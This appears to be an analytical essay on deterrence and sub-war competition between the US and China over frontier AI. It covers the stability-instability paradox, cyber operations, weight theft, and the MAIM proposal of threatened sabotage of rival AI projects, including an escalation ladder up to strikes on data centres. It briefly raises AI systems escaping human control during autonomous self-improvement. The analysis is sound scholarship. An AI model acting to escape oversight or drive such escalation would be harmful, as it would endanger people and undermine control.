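# Deterrence and competition below the threshold of war in the great-power rivalry over frontier AI

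## What the rivals compete over and what deterrence means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Building them takes enormous computing power, and only a few companies do it. Most of the leading companies are American, and some are Chinese. The American and Chinese governments both treat these systems as part of national power, and each tries to get ahead or hold the other back without starting a war. Great powers did much the same through most of the nuclear age. They spied on each other, put pressure on each other's economies and backed opposite sides in other countries' wars, but almost never fought each other directly. Scholars disagree about whether that restraint would survive a contest over frontier AI, because some think the winner could overturn the military balance that the restraint depends on.

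### Frontier AI as a national asset

An AI model is in practice a very long list of numbers. Its developer starts with random values, runs huge amounts of text, images and computer code through the model, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. The finished numbers, called the model weights, hold the model's capabilities, as Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. A thief could copy the weights by hacking or by getting physical access to the machines that store them, and would then have the model without paying to train it.

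The thief would still need compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), developers have for at least a decade turned ever larger amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance. As long as that holds, a country that cannot get enough advanced chips will struggle to keep up, however good its engineers are.

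Several American developers say publicly that they aim to build systems far more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match capable humans at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far outperform them.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give three reasons why a rival government might treat these developers' products as instruments of the state, even though the developers are private companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and others in China. The US government can buy what the companies make, and it has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military uses, with a ceiling of $200 million. Its ties with the companies may also tighten as the systems grow more powerful. And a rival may believe in close ties that do not exist. Their example is AlphaGo, which Google's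 DeepMind laboratory built to play the board game Go and which beat the best human players. Chinese military researchers consistently took it as a sign of American state power.

Events in late 2026 made the link harder to dismiss. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the agencies' guidance does not claim that anyone has broken the algorithms in question. Days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on one family of encryption methods, which it said had no practical consequences for today's systems. The finding may be modest, but a private laboratory had discovered something about encryption that the government thought worth a national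 warning, and intelligence services will not think of such a laboratory as an ordinary software firm.

Politicians had reached that view well before. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026) reports that the European Union's commissioner for digital technology calls AI capabilities "strategic assets". Europe has no company at the leading edge and worries about depending on the two superpowers. China's intentions are harder to read, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

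### Deterrence and the threshold of war

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, sorts the ways of doing so in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. His starting point is that a would-be attacker compares attacking with leaving things as they are. In rough terms an attack is worth making when

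p × B − C > S,

where p is the chance that it succeeds, B the benefit if it does, C the cost to the attacker, and S the value of the status quo.

Deterrence by denial lowers p. A government can hide, harden or defend its data centres, or spread the work over several sites so that losing one matters less. Deterrence by punishment raises C through the threat of retaliation. Mueller adds reassurance, which raises S. A rival that expects to live tolerably well with the outcome of the AI race has less reason to attack.

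Denial and punishment have different weaknesses. Denial requires a defender to make sacrifices in advance, perhaps by slowing its own research, and one neglected weak point can undo the whole effort. An attacker who risks almost nothing will also keep trying even at poor odds, and a cyberattack can be very cheap. Punishment demands little of the defender until it has to be carried out, but the rival must believe the threat is real, and the victim must know whom to punish. The culprit is obvious after a missile strike on a data centre but may not be after someone corrupts a piece of software.

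The threshold of war is the point at which hostile acts become open armed conflict. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. The attacker cannot be sure beforehand where that level lies, and the state under attack may not know either. Governments can try to remove this uncertainty by announcing a red line, but a precise one also shows the opponent how far it can safely go.

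Four kinds of activity fill the space beneath the threshold:

- Espionage is the theft of secrets. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages that they cannot read, in order to decrypt them once they have the means.
- Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption. The best-known digital case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel.
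- Economic coercion uses trade, money or supplies to weaken a rival or change its behaviour. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In November 2026 Trump defended selling China some chips while opposing its access to the most sophisticated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'*.
- In a contest through third parties the rivals work against each other in or by way of another country. The United States has armed Ukraine against Russia without going to war with Russia itself.

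### The claim of a decisive advantage, and the doubts

Some argue that a lead in frontier AI, unlike a lead in most things that states spy on and quarrel over, could become a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest use the term for a state that can get its way by every means of power, military or otherwise, and can keep that position for good.

The case for it starts with AI research. AI programs already write much of the code that this research depends on. If they come to design their own successors, each generation could produce the next one faster, which Rendall and colleagues, like many others, call an intelligence explosion. A small head start would then grow into a large one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, thinks that a lead of only months could separate roughly human-level systems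 from substantially superhuman ones. He expects that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Past some point the leader could also prevent anyone from catching up. Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts have in mind: weapons and cyberattacks that nobody can resist, defences that stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

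Nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle. A state may be far ahead in everything else and still be unable to force its will on a rival that can destroy several of its cities. Patell and Guest therefore treat a decisive advantage as possible only if the leader can push the expected harm from retaliation below the level it would find unacceptable. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a sense of how demanding that is. Let V be the value of a successful disarming strike, π the probability that the strike works, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, and so the prize must be worth at least

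V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose I is negligible. If the chance of success, π, is one half, the prize has to be worth as much as the damage from nuclear retaliation, D. If π is one in ten, the prize has to be worth nine times as much. Even if π is nine in ten, it has to be worth a ninth of that damage, which could be the loss of the country's main cities. An AI lead would have to bring π very close to one or make D small.

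James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could make either a disarming strike or missile defence reliable. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps that could not be fully rehearsed, and he does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also make the task harder with decoys. Missile defence faces a similar problem, since hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and a state that no longer trusts its missiles could smuggle a bomb into the enemy's country. Russia has already been developing another alternative, partly out of worry about American missile defences. Its Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to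 travel long distances on its own.

Fearon's favourite example is North Korea. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, yet it can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. Extra wealth or better drones from AI would not change that.

This argument is persuasive, but less so for a state that lacks time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points to the Columbia class, the United States' next ballistic-missile submarine. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, a rival might find ways to defeat such a system faster than its owner could modify it. Fearon concedes that a scramble to restore secure retaliation could itself be dangerous. Much of the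 disagreement is about how fast a state could respond relative to its rival's progress, which nobody can measure in advance.

Some reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would bring military dominance have little to do with nuclear weapons. Even a brilliant design takes time to turn into factories, production lines and trained units, whether a person or an AI produced it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), suggest that military strength may continue to depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. A state would then need a very large lead in AI to dominate, which may be hard to establish. Other analysts expect spies to erase any advantage before its owner can use it.

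A government can act without settling this argument. Mueller holds that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on leaders' beliefs and expectations about it. A leader who thinks a rival is about to become permanently safe from retaliation may consider a preventive attack, one made now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Patell and Guest think such a leader might even accept some risk of nuclear war if the alternative looked like the end of the state. They say the leader would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy its rivals. Doubt about any of these beliefs weakens the motive to attack.

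Mueller suggests that China might prefer a milder response, which is to let the Americans go first, steal what they learn and put it to better use. Wrecking American laboratories would undermine that plan. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the low end. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a stand-off in which the threat of sabotage deters any bid for AI dominance.

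### The actors and the open question

The United States and China are the main rivals, but other actors matter too. AI companies lobby for their own interests. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, but Russia matters because of its nuclear arsenal. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that American AI developers rely on. Mueller notes that in a war over the island, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry, even if AI played no part in causing the war.

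When the leaders of the three nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but they announced no arms-control talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces that wording to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Hours before the meeting, Trump had told an interviewer that the United States and China spy on each other, and that he might not stop if Beijing asked him to. The two statements are compatible. According to what theorists call the stability-instability paradox, the declaration could make such spying safer, because lesser conflict becomes less risky to start when both sides are sure that all-out war will not happen.

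That reasoning assumes that the outcome of the lesser conflict doesn't affect the greater one. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had large, well-protected arsenals, a stolen blueprint or a lost proxy war did not take away either side's ability to retaliate. Stolen model weights or a wrecked training run might take it away, if the believers in decisive advantage are right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an extreme case, an AGI race in which the loser has no second strike and ends up with almost nothing. Waiting means survival in a nuclear stand-off, but in this model it protects nobody. The result depends on the assumption that the winner dominates totally, which Fearon disputes. If he is right, and leaders know it, the rivals have new tools for an old and survivable kind of competition. If he is wrong, or if enough leaders think he is, the pattern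 that kept nuclear rivals from war may not hold, because the lesser contest could change, or seem to change, who wins the greater one.

Nobody has observed two nuclear powers race to superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Theory and formal models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. Historical cases involve real decisions by frightened governments, but only a few are closely comparable, and none involved a technology that might improve itself. War games simulate the relevant situation, but the players don't fear real consequences. The public record of espionage and sabotage includes only what someone caught or chose to reveal, so the most successful operations are probably missing. Security assessments rate a company's defences but don't show whether anyone will attack them. Economic figures measure capacity, which a government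 may be unable or unwilling to use. Official documents record what governments want rivals, allies and voters to hear.

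## The theory that stable nuclear deterrence permits lesser conflict

### Snyder, Jervis and the defence of Europe

The claim that nuclear peace makes smaller conflicts safer dates from the Cold War, when the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set it out in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". He argued that nuclear weapons had added a second balance to the old balance of power, in which states weighed their armies and allies against each other, and that the two balances affected each other. If neither side can destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, and both know this, neither will start a nuclear war on purpose. Smaller fights then become more tempting, because both sides have little reason to fear that one will lead to nuclear war.

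"Stability" here means strategic stability, which Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, defines as a low likelihood that a conventional war will turn nuclear. Kapur notes that this likelihood depends on what decision-makers perceive, so it can change even if the weapons stay the same. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, describe two other kinds. Crisis stability means that one side's moves in a crisis reduce the other's incentive to do something dangerous. Arms-race stability means that when one side builds weapons, the other responds by building fewer or less dangerous ones. A rivalry can have one kind without the others. Snyder's reasoning would still apply if the United States and China raced hard to build better AI, as long as both remained certain that a nuclear war would be suicidal.

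American planners met the problem in the mid-1950s. As Kapur recounts, the United States had promised to defend Western Europe against a Soviet army that looked far stronger. In 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its own western territory, although later scholars questioned how large an advantage this was. Washington compensated by threatening nuclear retaliation, but that threat lost credibility as the Soviet arsenal grew. An American president might fight a nuclear war over American soil but would hardly sacrifice American cities for France or Germany. Soviet leaders could therefore hope to win a conventional war without it turning nuclear. Nikita Khrushchev used this argument when he threatened to act against Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

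Snyder recognized the opposite argument too. If neither side fears a sudden all-out strike, a war has more room to escalate gradually, and that prospect may deter both sides from starting one. Robert Jervis, who restated the paradox in the 1980s, emphasized the fear of escalation in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Leaders cannot be sure of controlling a war, because commanders misread orders, weapons get overrun, and a losing government may gamble. On this view, leaders hold back because even a small war between nuclear powers carries some of the danger of a large one.

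The United States tried to make the Soviet Union feel that danger. It stationed troops in Europe partly as a trip wire, so that any invasion would kill Americans and draw the United States into the war. It also placed short-range nuclear weapons where an advancing army would either capture them or provoke their use. At the strategic level, it prepared limited nuclear strikes, which a president might find easier to order than an all-out attack. All of these measures deliberately raised the risk that a Soviet invasion would lead to nuclear war.

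The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Kapur argues that this does not refute the paradox, because the American countermeasures may have worked. He may be right, but his argument makes the theory hard to test against the European case, since an invasion would have confirmed it and the lack of one is also compatible with it.

### Kapur's objection and the question of who is weaker

Most scholars who wrote about India and Pakistan used the paradox to explain why the two kept fighting after they acquired nuclear weapons. Kapur noticed that they disagreed about how it worked. Some thought fear of nuclear escalation made small attacks possible, while others attributed them to a lack of that fear. He then argued that the effect in South Asia is the opposite of what Cold War logic predicts, because the challenger there is the weaker side.

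Pakistan wants to change the dividing line in Kashmir, while India would accept the existing one. Pakistan could hold its own at the border for the first few weeks of a war, but India could then bring up its larger army. Kapur cites an estimate of about 25 Indian divisions against 21 Pakistani ones after three weeks, and 28 against 21 after six. If both governments were sure that a war would stay conventional, India could answer any incursion with a full-scale offensive and win, so real strategic stability should make Pakistan cautious.

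Pakistan armed insurgents in Indian Kashmir and sent its own soldiers across the Line of Control at Kargil in 1999, and India did not respond with a full-scale war. Kapur argues that Pakistan can risk a small incursion because it is unlikely to cause a nuclear war directly, while India hesitates to launch a full-scale offensive because that might well cause one. The danger of nuclear war also attracts foreign mediators, who Pakistan hopes will get it a better settlement than it could get alone. Benazir Bhutto, a former Pakistani prime minister, told Kapur that senior army officers were convinced that India "could not resort to conventional war" because of Pakistan's nuclear deterrent.

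Interviews years after the event are imperfect evidence, since politicians like to present their policies as more calculated than they were. Kapur grants that the Pakistani army's institutional biases led to poor decisions. His mechanism would also fail if the smallest raid were likely to start a nuclear war immediately, because Pakistan would not risk a raid. The protection Pakistan gets from its nuclear weapons can weaken over time. After Kargil, according to a senior Indian officer whom Kapur quotes, many Indian policymakers decided that Pakistan was bluffing and would not use nuclear weapons "until it is half gone".

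His objection leaves the paradox intact for Europe, but anyone applying the paradox elsewhere has to ask which side wants change and which is stronger in non-nuclear fighting. In the contest over AI, both answers depend on who is judging. Most of the leading developers are American, so Washington would see a Chinese attempt to steal or wreck their work as an attack by the weaker side on the status quo. Beijing could see an American attempt to build superintelligence first as the real attempt to overturn the status quo.

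Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, conclude that the United States and China are more likely to fight a limited war, mainly at sea, than the Cold War blocs were to fight one on land in Europe. Their shorter essay, *The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, attributes the difference to geography. Central Europe was so compact and crowded that no war there could have stayed small. Research from the early 1980s suggested that NATO would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a significant share of the Soviet Union's 20,000 tanks, and that perhaps a million people would have died. In a war over Taiwan, both sides might believe that they could confine the fighting to the island and the surrounding sea and air. The United States also has no trip-wire force on Taiwan, and Chinese leaders might convince themselves that it would stay out.

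This argument rests partly on the judgement that Taiwan is not an existential stake for the United States. That is plausible if only the island's military and political value is considered. It would be less plausible if frontier AI decided the military balance, because American developers depend on Taiwanese chips. A Chinese leader who expected American restraint might then be relying on an outdated estimate of the island's value to the United States.

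### How much risk a loss can justify

A small calculation helps to compare these arguments. Suppose that a rival is about to take something from a defender, and that the loss would be worth L. The defender can stop it, but only by a step that carries a chance r of a war costing the defender 100. If it does nothing, it loses L. If it acts, its expected loss is r × 100. Acting makes sense only if

r < L / 100.

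Suppose war would be a loss of 100 and a rival's theft of a weapon design a loss of 2. The defender should accept a risk of war of up to 2 percent to prevent the theft. Many measures that would hurt a nuclear-armed rival may look riskier than that, so the defender complains, expels a few diplomats and tolerates the theft. The rival can make the same calculation, so it expects to get away with it. If losing the design would instead destroy strategic parity, the rough equality that keeps either side from dictating to the other, the loss might be 50, and the defender should accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

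The numbers are invented, and the rule assumes that the step always works. If it works only half the time, the acceptable risk halves, to 1 percent for the weapon design and 25 percent for parity. The comparison still shows how much depends on the paradox's main assumption, that a lesser conflict leaves the strategic balance unchanged. Soviet spying did leave it unchanged, so L stayed low and the United States could be patient.

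Kapur's argument fits the same inequality. Pakistan's nuclear weapons raise r, the risk India runs by responding with full force, while L stays small in each incursion. Hiim and Tunsjø's argument is mostly about L. Losing Western Europe would have been a disaster for the United States, so its threats were believable, whereas losing Taiwan would hurt it less.

The rule also has a weakness that a patient rival can exploit. Twenty-five thefts worth 2 each add up to 50, the same loss as if parity had disappeared in a day. A defender that considers them one at a time, and whose only response carries a 3 percent risk of war, will never respond. If it treated the thefts as one campaign and could stop them all at once, a risk of up to 50 percent would be worth running, but governments rarely know at the first theft that twenty-four more will follow.

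### The paradox in cyberspace

Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, attribute the growth of hacking, the obvious modern case of lesser conflict, partly to the success of deterrence elsewhere. A challenger blocked on one route has an incentive to "design around" the obstacle. Germany could not match the British navy on the surface, so it turned to submarines. The United States used the Stuxnet worm to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war, and Russia tried to influence the 2016 American election without an open confrontation. China combined cyber campaigns with island-building and aggressive manoeuvres by merchant ships, all well below the level at which the United States would have retaliated by force. Their 2018 chapter, "Coercion through Cyberspace", discusses the stability-instability paradox by name.

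There may be a simpler reason why hacking has not led to war. Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberwar cannot conquer anything by itself and can seldom coerce anyone. In his view, it mostly supplements other kinds of force and adds to the advantages of already powerful states. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Elements of Deterrence* that cyberspace suits deception much better than war. If so, defenders tolerate hacking because L is usually small, and would do so even without nuclear weapons.

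In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) identify a dangerous exception, which is cyber operations against nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. A nuclear arsenal deters because the enemy knows about it, but secret access to the enemy's command system is useful only until the enemy discovers it. A state that has secretly disabled some of its rival's missiles therefore cannot announce this, because the rival would repair the fault. In a crisis, both states then stand firm, the rival because it trusts its deterrent and the intruder because it knows that some of the missiles won't work. Gartzke and Lindsay call this situation unusual, but it shows that an intrusion that kills nobody can make nuclear war more likely.

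Healey and Jervis think that cyber capabilities have worked as a pressure-release valve in the relatively peaceful period since 1991 by giving leaders nonlethal ways to act. In an acute crisis, they argue, the same capabilities can speed up escalation. The reassuring record of the last few decades comes almost entirely from calm conditions, so it is weak evidence about how rivals would behave if one of them thought it was about to lose an AI race.

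In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence is the wrong model for most of what happens in cyberspace. Networks keep states in constant contact, and new flaws appear all the time, so there is no lasting calm for threats to preserve. A government that waits to be attacked falls behind. States usually exploit a flaw and take what they want before the other side can close it, without making any demand. Through repeated contact, rivals still learn what the other will tolerate, and they generally stop short of effects that would amount to an armed attack. The three theorists describe this as a tacitly agreed competition.

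American policy moved in this direction in 2018, when the Pentagon adopted "defending forward", or disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. The Cato Institute has published the opposite advice, favouring a mainly defensive posture with better protection for American systems and only limited operations that avoid escalation.

All these writers would expect a lot of hacking and very little open war, so seeing that pattern cannot settle which of them is right. But if nuclear stability causes the hacking, rivals with nuclear weapons should hack each other more than similar rivals without them do. If constant contact between networks causes it, nuclear weapons should make little difference. Gartzke expects hacking to change the balance of power rather little, while Fischerkeller and his colleagues think many small gains can add up to a strategic one. Their theory therefore rejects the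 paradox's main assumption, though only for losses that build up slowly, like the twenty-five thefts.

### Whether frontier AI breaks the assumption

The copying of an AI model could be a much larger loss than any ordinary theft, and it could happen all at once. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents the most dramatic version of this argument. It claims that the first state to build AGI would gain such a large and lasting advantage that the nuclear stalemate would turn into a race. According to the essay, Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The essay calls this situation the "suicide region", in which the threat of mutual destruction no longer restrains either government because both regard certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe.

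The essay mostly assumes that the winner gets everything, which is the point in dispute. It also concludes too quickly that a government can rationally ignore the danger of extinction because both sides share that danger while only the winner enjoys the prize. That is true only if the government's own decision to race doesn't change the total danger. If racing makes both sides less careful, then slowing down reduces the danger a little, which gives even a completely selfish government some reason to do it. The essay uses "preemption" to mean releasing an unfinished system before the rival can release one, not attacking the rival.

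A less dramatic argument seems stronger. The tacit limits that Fischerkeller and his colleagues describe depend on visible harm, because governments can recognise an act that resembles an armed attack. Ruining a training run or copying model weights need not injure anyone or cause physical damage. Both would fall well within those limits even if the victim lost its strategic position as a result. Rivals who had learned over decades what each other would tolerate could then cause a loss of 50 with a kind of act that had always been worth 2.

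The victim might also misjudge an intrusion. Lindsay and Gartzke point out that the same methods are used to collect intelligence and to disrupt infrastructure, so an intrusion is weak evidence of the intruder's purpose. A company that finds foreign hackers in its network may not know whether they came to copy a model, to corrupt it or just to look around. Lindsay and Gartzke add that new capabilities have no history of use or shared norms about what is proportionate, and that an attempt to de-escalate could even provoke a preemptive attack.

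The first objection is that progress may be gradual. If AI systems improve by modest steps and armies take years to use them, each theft does little harm, and the victim has time to respond in safer ways, such as improving its security or speeding up its own work. This lowers L for any single act. But the losses from repeated thefts can still add up, and a slow decline may be harder to act against than a sudden one because at no point does acting seem worth the risk.

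Fast imitation also makes a lead less valuable. If a rival can reproduce any advance within months, by theft or by its own research, the lead may not last long enough to use. When the state that is behind copies the leader's model, it moves towards parity. The leader loses a possible advantage, which may be painful, but it does not become defenceless. Sabotaging the follower's work or imposing an effective chip embargo on it widens the gap. The acts that would most threaten parity may therefore be those that keep a follower from catching up, while theft might even calm the follower. However, a thief with more compute could overtake its victim, and a state that relies on theft to keep up could be alarmed when the leader improves its security.

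Surviving nuclear arsenals are the most important reason to think that the assumption still holds. If Fearon is right about disarming strikes and missile defence, a country that falls far behind in AI loses influence and perhaps much of its wealth, but it can still refuse an ultimatum. In the calculation, its loss might be 10 rather than 50, which justifies taking much less risk. But countries must work continually to preserve their ability to retaliate. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* warned in the 1950s that deterrence "is not automatic", when many people believed that the mere existence of nuclear weapons had made world war impossible. AI-assisted hacking of nuclear command systems could weaken the ability to retaliate long before anyone builds superintelligence.

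These arguments are more persuasive against a sudden and total victory than against the possibility of any serious shift. A government does not have to be convinced of a shift before its behaviour changes, though. Let q be the chance, in its leaders' minds, that a theft will cost them parity, worth 50. Otherwise the theft costs the usual 2. The expected loss is then

50q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 48q.

If the chance of decisive advantage is one in ten, this comes to 6.8, so the leaders should accept more than three times as much risk of war as they would for ordinary spying. If the chance is one in four, it comes to 14. A government could therefore think decisive advantage unlikely and still respond to a theft from an AI laboratory in a way it would never have considered for a stolen aircraft design.

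That would make lesser conflict more dangerous, but not necessarily make war more common. A rival that expected a harsher response might steal less, consistent with Jervis's emphasis on the fear of losing control. War becomes more likely mainly if the two sides value the same act differently, so that the thief thinks it is taking something worth 2 while the victim thinks it is losing 50. Trump's relaxed remark that the United States and China spy on each other suggests that he, at least, still puts such acts near the lower figure. But he may not have been thinking of model weights, and nothing he said indicates how Chinese leaders would value an American operation that set back their own AI programme.

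## The argument for deterrence by threatened sabotage of AI projects

If a state could lose its strategic position because its AI project was wrecked, a rival government might threaten to wreck the project to hold that state back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, built a strategy on that idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They called the stand-off they expected Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Several analysts thought the paper identified a real problem but doubted its solution. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to most of the criticism in September 2025.

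### The argument step by step

The argument is that a rival that builds superintelligence threatens every other state, whether or not it can control the system. If the rival stays in control, Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any one weapon than about how fast it could invent and field the next one. In their example, Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system peacefully. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the rival's allies.

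This first premise is easier to defend than the claim about decisive advantage alone, because a government that agreed with Fearon that its nuclear arsenal would survive could still fear an AI system that nobody controls. But while a state that fears domination can protect itself by catching up, a second reckless project only adds to the danger of losing control.

The second premise is that AI projects are easy to disable. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most laboratories as lax and think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer would need a lot of time and money to fix these weaknesses, and would lose ground in the race while doing so.

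The third premise is that states will use this opportunity when a project frightens them enough. Intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so they would not need much persuading. Every government can follow this reasoning, so each should expect a bid for sole possession of superintelligence to fail and has little reason to make one.

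The original paper presents MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it blurs the two. The distinction matters because states might drift into mutual sabotage that nobody should want, or reject a stand-off that would have been safer than the alternatives.

### The red line, the ladder and the upkeep

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an "intelligence recursion" as the development most worth deterring, by which they mean fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which people use AI as an aid. Thousands of AI programs would design their own successors, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has imagined AI doing ten years of research in one year, or even in a month. At the slower rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress.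 People would also supervise the work least when AI systems had the most freedom to shape their successors.

Rivals would respond with an escalation ladder of increasingly severe acts. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, adds some detail to the original version. Together they run roughly as follows:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the rival has got.
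2. Covert sabotage, which degrades a training run or damages equipment without anyone claiming responsibility.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Physical attacks, from the assassination of leading researchers to missile strikes on data centres and their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Delaney's list extends to the use of nuclear weapons.

With a ladder, the victim can stop its project at each stage, and the attacker can find out whether a mild measure is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks have failed to make a line clear, a state can use an early attack to show its rival that the rival has crossed it. But the step from the third rung to the fourth is very large. Delaney notes that China seems unable to launch long-range missiles at the United States that Americans would know to be non-nuclear. A Chinese strike on an American data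 centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

The proponents accept that MAIM has to be maintained. They say governments should discuss red lines and the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from towns so that an attack kills fewer people, and help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. They add that governments should eventually accept inspection, perhaps aided by AI tools and methods for verifying where chips are.

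Governments should also avoid protecting their AI projects so well that sabotage becomes impossible. This is a strange request, since it means deliberately leaving some of a country's most valuable facilities exposed. Barnett and Scher (2025) show in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the acceptable range is narrow, because security has to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it.

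### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, each side keeps its weapons and threatens to retaliate if the other attacks, whereas under MAIM, a state threatened by a rival's AI project acts before the rival finishes it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The proponents were less clear in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that destabilizing projects "will provoke retaliation", which suggests punishment after the fact. In Mueller's terms, MAD is deterrence by punishment, while MAIM works mainly by denial, because it lowers the chance that the project succeeds.

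Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage preemption. Preemption usually means forestalling an imminent attack, and sabotaging an unfinished AI system looks more like a preventive attack. They try to justify the term by arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, instead call the threat "unilateral and coercive".

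A government that bombed a data centre would have to defend the decision to its allies and its own public. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is fair, but MAD became accepted after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons did, whereas governments would have to accept MAIM before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

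Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, so a leader who received a doubtful warning could usually afford to wait. But if a rival may be weeks from superintelligence, waiting is the dangerous choice. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, but say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

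### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

MAIM depends on governments knowing what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they will not know enough. Chips and data centres are comparatively easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave fewer traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Research is also spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and the American and Chinese governments have reason to mislead each other about their progress. Even successful spying can raise tensions, because an agent who gets close enough to measure a laboratory's progress can also steal its secrets.

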